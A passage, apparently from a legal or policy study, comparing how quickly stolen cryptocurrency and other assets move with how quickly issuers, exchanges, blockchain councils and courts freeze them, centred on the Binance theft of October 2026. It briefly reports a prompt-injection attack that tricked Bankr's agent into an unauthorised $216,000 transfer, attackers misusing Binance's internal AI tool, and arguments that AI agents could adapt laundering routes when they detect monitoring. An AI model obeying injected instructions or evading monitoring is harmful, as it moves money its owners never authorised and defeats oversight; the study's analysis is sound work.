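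Market depth is a more serious limit. Someone who sells a large amount at once runs out of buyers at the best price and has to accept lower offers, a loss that traders call slippage. Head Topics' *North Korea Linked to Crypto Theft of About $6.4 Billion, Chainalysis Says* reports that after the Binance theft of October 2026, the thieves swapped $325 million in stablecoins for $285 million in ether within about 20 minutes, before the issuers could freeze the stablecoins. They gave up $40 million, or 12 per cent, to get a token that no issuer can freeze.

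The thieves also lost money when they had more time. The Block's *North Korean hackers launder $242 million of Binance loot via Tron* (2026) cites an analyst's estimate that about $22 million of the $242 million went on fees, slippage and price changes over two days. A week after the theft, the thieves had swapped about $50 million of their XRP, another token, and still held about $226 million of it, according to The Block's *Elliptic says Binance hackers swapped stolen tokens for $124M in bitcoin* (2026). Chainalysis's head of research, Eric Jardine, says in Cryptoast's *Hack de Binance* that they had too much money for their usual laundering channels to absorb.

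A thief who wants to spend the proceeds usually has to exchange them for ordinary money, which takes a willing exchange or broker. Investigators have their best chance of blocking the thief at this step. The tracing company Elliptic estimated in early November that the Binance thieves had cashed out only a negligible amount, despite tens of thousands of transfers. Voice of America's *КНДР конвертувала у біткоїни понад $200 млн викраденої з біржі Binance криптовалюти* recounts that after the Bybit theft, thieves laundered 499,000 ether in ten days but needed months to turn it into cash. Jardine says the launderers in that case have still not finished, more than a year and a half later.

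Thieves may also wait to avoid attracting attention. Global Ledger found that they often delay cashing out until investigators are watching less closely. After the Drift theft, the thieves moved most of the proceeds to Ethereum within hours and then left them untouched. TRM Labs expects that group to sell the proceeds over months or years.

A different North Korean group stole $292 million from KelpDAO, another cryptocurrency project, on 18 April. It left about $75 million of this on Arbitrum, a network whose security council can freeze assets in an emergency. After the council froze that money, the thieves rushed to swap about $175 million of the rest, mostly into bitcoin. A freeze that catches only some of the assets can therefore cause the rest to be moved sooner. This supports applying for freezing orders in secret, and it suggests that claimants should notify every custodian at the same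 time if they can.

### Bank money, shares and land

Most debtors keep their wealth in other forms, which differ both in how quickly a transfer can finish and in who could stop it.

| Asset | Usual time to complete a transfer | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin or ether in a self-hosted wallet | Seconds to about an hour | Only the holder |
| Stablecoins in a self-hosted wallet | Seconds to minutes | The issuer |
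| Money in a British bank account | Seconds | The banks |
| American shares held with a broker | One business day after the sale | The broker |
| Registered land in England | Weeks or months | The buyer's lawyers or HM Land Registry |

Bank money can move about as fast as cryptocurrency, and the main difference is that a bank always holds it. Marino and Juels (2026) emphasize this contrast in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, noting that banks can often reverse a payment even after it has gone through. Their claim that blockchain accounts "can never be frozen" is too strong, since issuers can block stablecoins, as the paper later acknowledges.

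Shares and land take longer to move. An investor can sell American shares instantly, but the trade settles on the next business day, and the proceeds go to a broker, which a claimant can notify of a freezing order. A buyer of registered land in England becomes the legal owner only when HM Land Registry records the change. A claimant with a freezing order can ask the registry to enter a restriction that stops it from registering a sale without the court's permission.

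An AI agent does little to speed up the sale of property. It could instruct an estate agent at midnight, but the sale would still need a buyer, lawyers and registration. If a debtor's main asset is a warehouse, a court that takes two weeks to act may be quick enough.

### What scripts already do

A script, meaning a program that follows fixed instructions, can act within seconds or repeat an action millions of times without AI. *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (Dau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines a scam in which fraudsters create addresses that resemble ones the victim has used before, hoping the victim will pay the wrong one. It counts more than 56 million bait transfers involving these addresses between November 2022 and May 2025. Individual scam addresses tended to repeat the same patterns, which suggests automation. Victims mistakenly paid about $166 million.

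The laundering after the Binance theft was also automated. By early November, the thieves had used more than 20,000 wallets on 16 blockchains and made more than 65,000 transactions, according to Elliptic. That is about one transaction every ten seconds and one new wallet every 30 seconds. Elliptic rejected speculation that AI agents were behind this pace, saying that "nothing we have seen shows an AI agent making decisions."

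COINTURK's *Elliptic, Binance saldırısında yapay zeka izi bulunmadığını açıkladı* gives Elliptic's reasons for concluding that the pattern of transactions fitted scripts that people had written and were supervising. When a transaction failed, the software sent the same one again, whereas an agent might have worked out why it had failed and tried another way. The thieves also reused the same amounts and tested new routes with small sums before sending large ones. Chainalysis likewise refers only to automation.

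This is good evidence that scripts made the transfers, but weaker evidence about who or what planned them. A blockchain records transfers, but not how anyone decided on them. If an AI agent had written a simple script and left it running, the transactions would look much the same. On 30 October, the thieves started using six different services for moving tokens between blockchains, all within 100 minutes. Elliptic could not tell whether people or some other automated system had chosen those services.

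### What an agent could add

If scripts can already move assets in seconds, an agent's advantage has to come from its judgement. TRM Labs' *Autonomous AI Agents and Financial Crime* argues that an agent could choose routes according to market conditions, adjust the size of its transfers, and change its behaviour when it detects monitoring, and that this would leave less time to intervene. It offers no measured case of an agent moving assets faster than a script, and it concedes that ordinary scripts already increase speed. Like Global Ledger, TRM Labs sells monitoring tools.

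The obstacles that slow thieves would mostly slow an AI agent too. An agent cannot make a blockchain settle faster. It might find better prices for a large sale, but it cannot create buyers, and it still needs an exchange or a broker to turn tokens into money. If waiting is the best way to avoid notice, a capable agent would presumably wait as well. For very large thefts, agents may not shorten the 9.3 days by much.

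An agent's more important advantage may be that it can monitor assets constantly, whereas people sleep, hesitate and overlook things. TRM Labs find it almost inexplicable that the KelpDAO thieves left $75 million where a council could freeze it. Software that kept checking the funds might have avoided that mistake. A debtor's agent could similarly react to a letter from the claimant's lawyers, or to a payment that a bank had refused, before the debtor knew about it. Unlike a script, which can respond only to events its author foresaw, an agent can read an unfamiliar message and work out what it means for the assets.

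Working on many accounts at once is less new, since the Binance thieves' scripts ran thousands of wallets, but those wallets all worked in much the same way. An ordinary company may have accounts with four banks and two brokers, each with its own website, forms and security checks. A script for all six would take time to write and could fail whenever a website changed. An agent that can use websites could operate all six accounts without special programming, although a bank that required a fingerprint or a phone call would still slow it down.

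An agent may therefore make less difference to professional launderers, who already have good scripts, than to people who could not have written one. In an early sign of this, Marcin Zarakowski, who runs an asset recovery company, says in Global Ledger's report that AI tools are helping less experienced criminals enter cryptocurrency crime, but that these newcomers often do not know how to launder money efficiently. If agents gave them that knowledge, the slow cases that raise the average might become faster, even if the 2-second record never changed.

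### Signs of AI in the thefts of April 2026

After the Drift and KelpDAO thefts, TRM Labs wrote that its analysts had "begun to speculate" that North Korean hackers were using AI tools for research on targets and social engineering (tricking people into granting access). The Drift thieves had spent months winning employees' trust, including at in-person meetings. Bloomberg Law's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (15 May 2026) reports a firmer statement from TRM Labs, that the hackers appear to have used AI to select targets and design their attacks.

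Both accounts concern work done before the theft. Response time and escape time are both measured from the loss, so AI that helps a thief get in does not directly shorten either. It could still make the courts' job harder by increasing the number of thefts. Better preparation may also have an indirect effect, since the Drift thieves could empty the platform in 12 minutes only because they had spent weeks setting up the withdrawals.

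None of the reported signs of AI use concern how the proceeds were moved. TRM Labs says that Chinese intermediaries handled almost all of the later laundering in the KelpDAO case. It is also unclear how much these hackers needed AI. Yaffe-Bellany and Volz, in *Binance's $6.3 bn hack signals the start of a risky era*, quote Joshua Saxe, the technology chief of an AI security company, who thinks North Korea could have carried out the Binance theft before AI. He is more concerned that AI tools let many other people attempt similar thefts.

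### Agents that can already spend money

People already give AI agents access to money for lawful purposes, and Marino and Juels describe several ways to do it. Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Stripe have products that let an agent shop for a consumer through existing cards and accounts. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase offers AgentKit, a set of tools that let an agent run its own wallet and transfer tokens. The x402 payment standard lets websites charge agents small amounts in stablecoins.

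Their paper makes an argument about risk and contains no measurements of speed. They worry that nobody may be able to stop a harmful agent that controls a wallet, or even identify it as an agent. The worry about identification also applies to the evidence on thefts. If transactions by people, scripts and agents look alike on a blockchain, investigators may not notice when agents start to launder money.

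For a freezing order, the kind of access an agent has to the assets matters more than how clever it is. If the agent pays by card or bank transfer, it may move money quickly, but a block by the bank or card company will stop further payments once in place. If the agent has the key to a self-hosted wallet, the order has to take effect through the agent's owner or operator, or through the issuer if the assets are stablecoins.

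Some AI agents can already approve large transfers. CryptoPotato's *Crypto Hacks Drain $1.1B in First Half of 2026* reports that in May 2026 attackers tricked an agent belonging to Bankr into approving an unauthorised transaction of about $216,000. They used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the agent reads. The case shows that assets under an agent's control can be transferred without any decision by their owner. If a freezing order had covered those assets, they would have been transferred even if the respondent fully intended to obey it. The case is not evidence that agents help launderers, because the agent was working for the victim.

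### Debtors are not thieves

These figures all describe people who had already broken the law, had usually hidden their names and had little to fear from an English judge, rather than ordinary debtors who fear a judgment. An ordinary debtor typically has a known name, a business and a home, and risks prison by defying an order. Many debtors never try to hide anything. The *Mareva* charterers, for example, left their freight money in the bank, although one telex could presumably have moved it.

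The comparison could also understate how fast a debtor can move assets. The Binance thieves had trouble finding buyers and brokers because they held billions of dollars that the whole industry was watching. A debtor with £1 million in a bank or exchange account does not have this trouble, because the money is clean, the sum is small for the market, and nobody is tracing it. Such a debtor could move everything in an afternoon, and may have had weeks of warning from the claimant's letters. No public ledger records how often debtors do this or how long they take, and the thieves' times of 17 hours and 9.3 days cannot substitute for that data.

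When a company uses an AI agent to manage its cash, its assets may also move quickly for innocent reasons. Suppose the agent sends spare money to whichever country pays the most interest that night. The company's London account could be nearly empty when the bank receives notice of a freezing order the next morning, even though nobody at the company had heard of the claim or meant to avoid it.

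## The Binance theft of October 2026, minute by minute

Thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance on the evening of 29 October 2026, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The FBI attributes it to a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor. North Korea denies responsibility. Blockchains recorded when the assets left, and several people who tried to stop the transfers have told reporters when they acted, so the speed of the theft can be compared with the speed of the response.

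### The first four hours

All times below are in UTC. The transfer times come from Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack*. Most of the others come from The Straits Times' *Over sleepless nights, Binance fought to contain hack* and Mint's *Behind the scenes of crypto's biggest nightmare*, which use New York time, four hours behind UTC.

| Time (UTC) | The thieves | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
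| 20:05 to 20:09 | Take 233 million XRP, worth $296 million | |
| 20:20 | Take 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $1.47 billion | Binance's security team detects the breach |
| 20:24 | Take about $2.5 billion in ether, stablecoins and other tokens in one transaction | |
| 20:32 | | A user of the social network X posts about a possible "massive binance hack" |
| 20:38 | | A researcher contacts Tether |
| About 21:05 | Have by now swapped about $786 million of stablecoins for other tokens | Tether and Circle freeze about $1.8 billion |
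| 21:15 | | Binance acknowledges a "potential security issue" |
| 21:18 | | Circle announces that it has frozen more than $800 million |
| 21:25 | | Tether announces that it has frozen more than $1.5 billion |
| About 23:05 | Start taking another $38 million on two more blockchains | |
| 00:10, 30 October | | Binance shuts the thieves out of one of its main Ethereum wallets |

Most of the money was gone by 20:25. Binance's team noticed the breach when a little over $1 billion was missing, and the largest single transfer came four minutes later.

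Three accounts give roughly the same time for the first freezes. TRM Labs, cited in The Straits Times' *Frantic Binance hackers created windfall for crypto traders*, puts them about 40 minutes after the main Ethereum transfers. Crypto Valley Journal reports that they came about an hour after the outflows began. According to The Straits Times, Tether began freezing funds less than 30 minutes after the researcher's message.

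The US Secret Service has since said that its investigators identified and froze stolen funds "within minutes of the hack", according to a Justice Department statement reprinted in Texas Border Business' *U.S. Seeks to Recover Over $1B Stolen by North Korea*. If the remark refers to these freezes, it understates how long they took. It may also overstate the agency's role, at least in Circle's freeze. Coin Insider's *DOJ Seeks $1.1B USDC Forfeiture Linked to Binance Hack* reports that the Justice Department's court papers describe Circle as having blocked the tokens voluntarily.

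The theft was still going on while the issuers were freezing its proceeds. Customers' deposits kept arriving in a wallet that the thieves could empty, and the thieves emptied it several more times before Binance shut them out, almost four hours after the main Ethereum transfer. These later amounts were smaller, but the issuers had to keep adding new addresses to their lists as they appeared.

### Deciding that it was a theft

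At first, nobody outside Binance could be sure that anything was wrong. Chainalysis analysts had to rule out an innocent transfer between Binance's own wallets, and within the first hour they decided to label the tokens as suspected stolen funds. "We still have to have that human in the loop," Tom McLouth said, according to The National.

Taylor Monahan, a researcher at the non-profit security group SEAL, had the same doubts. When someone at another security firm posted in a group chat about strange transactions at Binance, she told herself to stay optimistic. By 20:38 she suspected a hack and wrote to Tether, which answered immediately but did not acknowledge one.

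The thieves used the delay to swap their stablecoins for other assets. If Tether and Circle had frozen everything at 20:38, they might have caught up to $786 million more, raising the share of the theft eventually frozen from 45 per cent to about 57 per cent. The $786 million and 57 per cent are upper limits, since the thieves may have made some of the swaps before 20:38.

A mistaken freeze would also have done harm. If Binance had been moving its own money, the issuers would have locked the world's largest exchange out of $1.8 billion that it might have needed for withdrawals. They could have lifted the freeze once the mistake was clear, but news of the freeze could have started a run on the exchange before then.

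The issuers accepted that risk on much less evidence than a court would want. Circle's chief executive called the event a "potential exploit" when he announced the freeze, and Tether's called it a "potential Binance exchange hack". Nobody had sworn a statement or identified a defendant. The response took only an hour largely because the issuers were willing to act on a suspicion.

Only Binance could have confirmed the theft at once, because it knew which transfers it had authorised. Mint reports that Binance worked with tracing companies on a list of addresses and then contacted the stablecoin issuers, but does not say when it contacted them. Binance first publicly acknowledged the theft about ten minutes after the freezes began. A quick message from the victim confirming a theft like this may be more useful than a complete list of addresses.

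### Why 45 per cent was frozen

By 3 November, Binance counted about $2.85 billion as frozen or intercepted, 45 per cent of the $6.34 billion it says it lost. Elliptic gives 44 per cent because it values the theft at $6.43 billion. Other estimates of the amount frozen or intercepted range from $2.7 billion to about $3 billion, depending on the date and what they include.

The overall share combines two very different results. According to Elliptic's figures in Voice of America, stablecoins made up 54 per cent of what the thieves took, or about $3.47 billion. The thieves swapped about $786 million of this before the freezes, which left roughly $2.69 billion. IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* reports that TRM Labs counted $2.67 billion of frozen stablecoins. The two companies value the theft slightly differently, so the match is partly luck, but it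 suggests that the issuers froze nearly all the stablecoins the thieves had not yet swapped.

Tether froze the most, about $1.57 billion. Financial Express' *Binance hack* reports that Ripple froze around $200 million and that World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, froze $27 million in stablecoins. The amount Circle froze seems to have grown after its first announcement, because US prosecutors later claimed more than $1.1 billion in its USDC.

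Almost nothing else was blocked in the early response. The main exception came from the Arbitrum network's security council, which froze 8,426 ether, worth about $19 million at that evening's price, and 74.6 million of the network's own tokens. TRM Labs estimated that about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether was out of reach. Lawyer Patrick Tan explains in CNA's *Gone in 20 minutes* that this money can now be stopped only if the thieves send it to an exchange or broker willing to freeze it, or if the police obtain the keys.

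The bitcoin had an escape time of about 15 minutes from the first outflow at 20:05, although according to Elliptic it had still not left the thieves' wallets on 9 November. The stablecoins the thieves failed to swap had no escape time, because the issuers could block them wherever the thieves sent them. The thieves evidently understood the difference, as they stole about 200,000 ether and soon held more than 420,000, using stablecoins to get much of the additional ether.

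When the same group robbed the exchange Bybit in February 2025, only about 3 per cent of the proceeds were frozen. Elliptic attributes the much higher share frozen after the Binance theft to the amount of stablecoins stolen. Companies may also have coordinated better, but that would have achieved little on the first night if the thieves had taken only bitcoin.

### What the thieves lost by hurrying

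The threat of a freeze also cost the thieves money on the tokens they managed to swap. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, estimates that they lost about $119 million by trading in haste. This estimate is broader than the $40 million figure, which covers only one set of swaps from stablecoins into ether.

They paid an average of about $2,657 for ether on exchanges that run as software on a blockchain, according to a fund manager who traded against them, while the price on another platform was about $2,300. They paid nearly 37 cents for TRX, the token of the Tron blockchain, when the wider market price was 33 cents. They sold $48 million of Ripple's stablecoin so abruptly that its price, meant to stay at a dollar, briefly fell to 81 cents.

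The Straits Times reports that Annanay Kapila, who runs a derivatives exchange, took the other side of some of these trades after he noticed the price of ether jumping while working late in London. He borrowed ether, sold it where the thieves had pushed the price up, and says he made 25 per cent in five minutes. Bitquery estimates that traders and automated trading programs captured about half of the $119 million. Another $29.5 million went to the operators who assemble and approve Ethereum transactions, because the traders bid against each other to have their transactions processed first.

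Binance had meanwhile suspended withdrawals, which kept many traders from moving funds to where they could profit. The price gaps therefore lasted longer than usual, and the thieves presumably got worse prices. This didn't help Binance recover anything, because the money went to whoever traded quickly enough.

It made sense for the thieves to hurry, because someone who expects an issuer to block a token within the hour does better to sell it for 85 per cent of its value than to keep it. Their losses came to less than 2 per cent of what they stole, which is unlikely to deter the next theft.

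### Whether an AI agent moved the money

There is no evidence so far that an AI agent moved any of the stolen assets. Binance's incident report says that the thieves started the theft by running a malicious script. Crypto Valley Journal reported that Elliptic could not tell in the first days whether AI agents were involved in the laundering. Elliptic later concluded that the launderers used scripts supervised by people, according to COINTURK.

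The pace of the transfers does not suggest an agent either. The main laundering wallet on Tron made 546 transfers at a median interval of 96 seconds, which a simple script could manage.

The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that on 20 October the attackers used an employee's infected computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two other engineers' devices. Binance's report, quoted in Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026), lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the techniques. This part of the break-in took place nine days before the theft and did not involve moving the assets.

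Nick Carlsen, an investigator at TRM Labs, thinks the group's new techniques suggest that it is using AI extensively in its recent hacks, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea's hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills*. But the group could empty most of these wallets in 20 minutes with a script, so it did not need an AI agent to move the assets before a court could freeze them.

### When the courts came in

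By the end of the first day, companies had frozen close to $3 billion. The first reported court authority came two weeks later, on 12 November, when the US Justice Department said that a court had allowed it to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the stolen assets, according to The Block's *DOJ moves to seize $1.2 billion from Binance hack* (2026). Mint's *US Details $2.7 Billion Freeze After North Korea's Binance Hack* shows that this was part of the money Tether and Circle had already frozen. The order therefore covered tokens that the thieves had been unable to move since October. On 23 November the department applied to have the USDC forfeited, a step towards returning it.

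Binance announced its own order on 18 November. The courts of the Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial district with its own legal system, had granted a worldwide freezing order for up to $6.5 billion against persons unknown. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi court grants Binance $6.5-billion freezing order to recover stolen assets* (2026) dates the order to 19 November, while Coin Insider's *Court Allows Blockchain Notices in Binance Recovery Case* dates it to 18 November. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because The Block's *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order from Abu Dhabi court* (2026) reported the announcement on the 18th.

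The issuers froze funds about an hour after the first outflow, and the freezes did not depend on a court order. The first reported court authority, in the US, came 14 days after the outflow, and the Abu Dhabi order came after 20 days.

The Abu Dhabi court may not need 20 days to act. Binance had less reason to hurry once the issuers had blocked the stablecoins, and by November it wanted an order to recover tokens rather than freeze them, because some of the companies holding frozen tokens would not return them without one. In *Vorotyntseva* an English judge froze assets less than a day after the lawyers gave warning, and a court might have acted as quickly for Binance. But even an order on 30 October would have come after the issuers had frozen most of what they could and after the bitcoin had left.

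The order could do little about the tokens in the thieves' own wallets. Elliptic counted about $2.35 billion in wallets linked to the theft as of 20 November, two days after the announcement, according to UA.News' *Elliptic detects $247 mln movement after Binance hack*, which relays a CoinDesk report. An earlier estimate was about $3.28 billion. Changes in bitcoin and ether prices may explain some of the fall, but the thieves or their launderers had also been moving tokens throughout those weeks.

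Few victims could expect as much help as Binance got. It had about 100 people in an emergency group within minutes, three tracing companies working through the night, and issuers who knew the whole industry was watching. Tether, which froze the most, was not among the 18 companies named in the Abu Dhabi case, and Binance has been dealing with it directly, according to Coin Insider's *Binance Reports $6.5B Worldwide Freezing Order*. Stephen Wilden, who was trying to recover 32 bitcoin, did not get similar cooperation from HTX.

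## Freezes by token issuers, exchanges and blockchain networks

Tether and Circle blocked the Binance thieves' stablecoins about an hour after the first outflow, without waiting for a court order. Other issuer freezes have taken much longer, partly because of how the tokens work and partly because issuers disagree about when they have the right to act.

### From a request to a working freeze

An issuer freeze starts with a request, which may come from the police, a claimant with a court order, or a researcher who has noticed a theft. Staff at the issuer then check that the address is correct and that the law or company policy supports a freeze. Outsiders cannot time this review because it leaves no trace on the blockchain. An existing relationship with the issuer presumably speeds it up, so a solicitor writing for one victim will probably wait longer than an agency the issuer already works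 with. The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* reports that Tether has brought the FBI and the US Secret Service onto its own platform and works with more than 360 law enforcement agencies.

Next, someone at the issuer has to approve the freeze by using a secret key to sign an instruction to the program that runs the token. USDC requires only one authorised signature, but USDT requires several, so after one key-holder submits a freeze, enough others must confirm it before it takes effect. Requiring several signatures stops a rogue employee, or a thief with one stolen key, from freezing people's money, but it also means every freeze has to wait for the slowest of the required signers.

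The network then has to include the instruction in a new batch of transactions, called a block, which usually takes only seconds on Ethereum. The freeze can still fail or be delayed, because the issuer has to pay a processing fee like anyone else. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight USDT freezes failed between October 2021 and February 2024 because the issuer had not provided enough to pay for processing them. In another case, the issuer offered too low a fee and the freeze waited more than three hours, during which the holder moved $100,000.

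### Money that left during the approvals

The first approval of a USDT freeze appears on the public blockchain before the freeze takes effect. AMLBot, a company that sells compliance tools, reports in *Tether Freeze Gap Becomes Laundering Loophole for Criminals* that more than $78 million in USDT moved on Ethereum and Tron between the start and the completion of freezes. In its main example, the delay was 44 minutes.

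Wu and colleagues measured the same gap on Ethereum alone. They found a median delay of 5.3 hours and 116 bursts of transfers during the gap, worth $73.7 million. Their total is similar to AMLBot's, but AMLBot counted two blockchains, so neither total confirms the other.

The 5.3 hours may also overstate the usual wait. A long gap leaves more time for a transfer, so gaps in which money moved will tend to be the longer ones. Some of the people who made those transfers probably did not know that a freeze was coming. The amount moved was also modest, about 5 per cent of the $1.41 billion in USDT that the same study found frozen.

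The gap matters more for a court order than one would expect from that percentage. If the issuer publishes its first approval hours before the freeze takes effect, it warns the respondent, which the court took care not to do. USDC avoids this because a freeze needs only one signature. Tether could presumably avoid it too, while keeping its several key-holders, by collecting their approvals privately and submitting them together.

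### When a freeze and a transfer compete

Even a freeze that needs only one signature is a transaction that the network must process. If the holder sends the tokens away while the freeze is waiting, the outcome depends on which transaction is processed first. On Ethereum, block producers decide the order and generally favour whoever pays more. An issuer can therefore fail to stop a transfer even if it has full legal authority over the token.

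Wu and colleagues collected the freezes of USDT and USDC on Ethereum from November 2017 to August 2025. They excluded freezes that the issuer later lifted, addresses that had never held the token, and shared services such as exchange wallets. The issuers froze about $1.52 billion at the remaining 1,990 USDT and 123 USDC addresses. At least 7.3 per cent of the USDT addresses and 18.7 per cent of the USDC addresses were already empty when the freeze took effect.

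An empty address does not prove that the issuer acted too slowly. The owner may have spent the money months before the freeze for unrelated reasons. An issuer may also deliberately block an empty address to stop a criminal from using it again. The USDC percentage is based on only 23 addresses.

The timing of the transfers is better evidence. The researchers grouped each address's outgoing payments into bursts and measured how long before the freeze each burst ended.

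| Time before the freeze | Bursts of transfers | Amount moved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 4 minutes | 9 | $26 million |
| 4 minutes to 26.5 hours | 504 | $181 million |
| 26.5 hours to 88 days | 6,331 | $1.63 billion |
| More than 88 days | 11,588 | $2.03 billion |

Only nine bursts, all in USDT, came close enough to the freeze for the researchers to call them races. They were large, with a median of $3.8 million. The closest ended 24 seconds, or about two Ethereum blocks, before the freeze, so none was a contest for position within a single block.

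The paper calls all of these bursts evasion, which is too strong. A burst qualified if it moved at least $1,000 and at least a tenth of the money available, which a payment to a supplier could easily do. The researchers excluded everything more than 88 days before the freeze. A cautious reading would count only the about $207 million that left in the last 26.5 hours. That is a real loss beside the $1.52 billion frozen, but faster processing would have saved little of it, because most of it left more than four minutes before the freeze, while the issuer was still reviewing the request, collecting approvals or unaware of the problem.

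The records do not show whether a person, a script or an AI agent sent the transfers. The nine bursts ended a median of 72 seconds before the freeze, and any of the three could easily have achieved that timing.

### What a bidding war would cost

Wu and colleagues also built a mathematical model of the race, in which the issuer and the holder bid for priority. If the issuer spends *b* and the holder offers *e*, the chance that the freeze comes first is:

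*chance of freezing = bʳ / (bʳ + eʳ)*

The exponent *r* measures how strongly the bids affect which transaction goes first. When *r* is 1, each side's chance of going first equals its share of the two bids. The holder pays only if the transfer succeeds, while the issuer pays either way and expects a penalty if the money escapes. The model assumes a penalty of at least twice the balance, because US sanctions law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction.

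With *r* set to 1 and $1 million at the address, the formulas give these results:

| Penalty the issuer expects | Issuer spends | Holder offers | Chance of freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $489,000 | $364,000 | 57% |
| $20 million | $2.57 million | $459,000 | 85% |

In the model, a rational issuer facing heavy penalties must bid, because otherwise the holder could win with a trivial payment. The model also implies that evasion will concentrate among a few specialists, who can spread the fixed costs of taking part over many customers. Issuers would then face fewer but more skilled opponents.

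The third result is that as penalties rise, the freeze becomes more likely to win, but the total that the two sides pay block producers for priority grows without limit. In the second row of the table, the issuer pays $2.57 million for an 85 per cent chance of freezing $1 million. At some point it would be cheaper for the issuer to control block production itself. Regulated companies, and indirectly their governments, would then influence the order of everyone's transactions.

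With *r* at 1, the model predicts total spending of more than a third of the balance. Nothing on this scale has happened yet. The fees the researchers recorded were typically no more than a few times the usual fee in the same block, which is trivial compared with a balance of millions. The assumption about penalties is also doubtful outside sanctions cases. The law sets a maximum fine, and an issuer that tried to freeze the money and narrowly failed might expect to pay much less. After an ordinary theft, the issuer may have had no duty to freeze anything before an order arrived.

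The model best fits a public trigger, such as a new entry on a sanctions list, because both sides learn of it at the same time. A secret freezing order need not start a race, because the holder has no reason to hurry if the claimant tells only the issuer and the issuer reveals nothing until the block is in place.

### Exchanges and whole networks

An exchange holds the keys to its customers' tokens, so it can refuse a withdrawal by changing an entry in its own accounts, without having to get a transaction into a block. This gives claimants a second chance to freeze money that an issuer has missed. In Wu and colleagues' data, at least $309 million from the frozen addresses had gone to regulated exchanges, mainly Binance, Crypto.com and Coinbase. The difficulty is that an exchange may be unwilling to act, as Wilden found when HTX sent him formulaic replies.

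Some blockchains can also stop transfers. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) cites a survey of 166 networks, of which 16 could already freeze funds and another 19 could add the ability with minor changes. Many financial programs that run on blockchains also have an emergency pause.

The two researchers compiled 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026, including thefts, frauds and economic collapses. An emergency stop could in principle have helped in 601 of them, and one was used in 130 cases. The researchers' figures on speed are based on the 52 cases in which they could verify when the stop came and who ordered it.

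| Who could order the stop | Cases | Median time to contain the loss | Average containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few key-holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| A council or committee with delegated powers | 9 | About 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| A vote or other community decision | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

Small groups act faster, but the slowest method, a community vote, has the best results. In these cases, however, the vote often came after somebody else had already stopped the money. In May 2025, thieves took $220 million from Cetus, a trading platform on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators, the operators who approve its transactions, froze $162 million of it by refusing to process transactions from two addresses. The community then voted to recover the money, with 90.9 per cent of the stake in favour. The study scores this as 73 per cent containment by vote, although the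 vote would have achieved nothing without the earlier freeze.

Stops that covered particular accounts or a single feature took a median of 90 minutes, against 114 minutes for those that covered a whole program or network. The narrower stops also contained slightly more of the loss on average, at 43.5 per cent against 40.4 per cent. These gaps are too small to prove much with 52 cases, but they do not support the idea that a broad shutdown is worth its side effects because it is quicker.

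Freezing stolen assets can have large side effects. When thieves attacked a bridge on BNB Chain in October 2022, the validators halted the entire network, so people with no connection to the theft could not make payments either. After an attack on the Flow blockchain in December 2025, its validators also halted the network at first, but the later recovery restricted only 1,060 addresses, fewer than one in 10,000.

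Elem and Talmon measure containment from the moment of detection, so these times exclude detection itself, which may be the longest step. After the Ronin theft of March 2022, six days passed before anyone noticed that $625 million was missing.

A power to stop transfers can also expire or be given up. In November 2025, thieves exploited a fault in Balancer, a trading program whose team could pause each pool of money only for a limited period after its creation. The designers had set this limit to assure users that no one could interfere with their money forever. The team paused the newer pools and contained the loss there, but the period for pausing the older pools had ended. The emergency committee of StakeWise, another project, recovered $20.7 million from the same thieves, and the StakeWise team then started a vote to give up the power used in the recovery.

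The choice also affects what a court can do. A judge can notify a company, or a committee whose members are known, and threaten them with contempt. If a stop requires votes from thousands of anonymous token holders, the claimant has no one to serve who could carry it out.

### Circle and the Drift theft

An issuer with the fastest controls available may still decide not to use them. The thieves who stole from Drift on 1 April 2026 converted much of what they took into USDC. The pseudonymous investigator ZachXBT traced more than $230 million of it from Solana to Ethereum, in over 100 transactions through a bridge run by Circle, the issuer of USDC. CryptoSlate's *Circle under fire as $230M in stolen USDC flows unblocked* reports that the transfers took place over several hours of the American business day. Other researchers found that the thieves had kept USDC in several wallets for one to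 three hours before moving it.

Circle did not block the tokens. If it had acted within an hour, as it did after the Binance theft, it could probably have caught many of them. Drift's customers accused Circle of watching the theft happen, and on 14 April one of them, Joshua McCollum, brought a class action in Massachusetts on behalf of more than 100 others, according to Criminal Defense Attorney Tampa's *Seizure of Frozen Crypto Wallets on Circle*. The British customs authority lost a comparable claim against Barclays, even though Barclays, unlike Circle, had already received a court order when the money left.

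Circle answered that it had no right to act. In *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026), Circle wrote that it freezes USDC only when an appropriate authority legally compels it to, and that "the power to freeze is also the power to chill". Its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, told a press conference in Seoul that Circle acts "at the direction of law enforcement or the courts", according to PYMNTS's *Circle CEO Defends Company’s Response to Stablecoin Hacks* (2026). He said that a private company would face a "moral quandary" if it made such decisions alone.

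Tether takes the opposite view and often blocks stolen tokens within hours. *Tether extends $127.5 million in funding to crypto platform Drift* (Kubinec, 2026) reports that Tether offered Drift that sum in loans and grants, and that Drift will settle trades in USDT instead of USDC when it reopens. One Solana marketer exchanged $45,000 of USDC for USDT to reward Tether, and compared the swap to voting. Customers who choose tokens this way give issuers a business reason to freeze readily, so an issuer that presents its policy as a matter of principle may also have a commercial motive.

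### Sixteen business wallets

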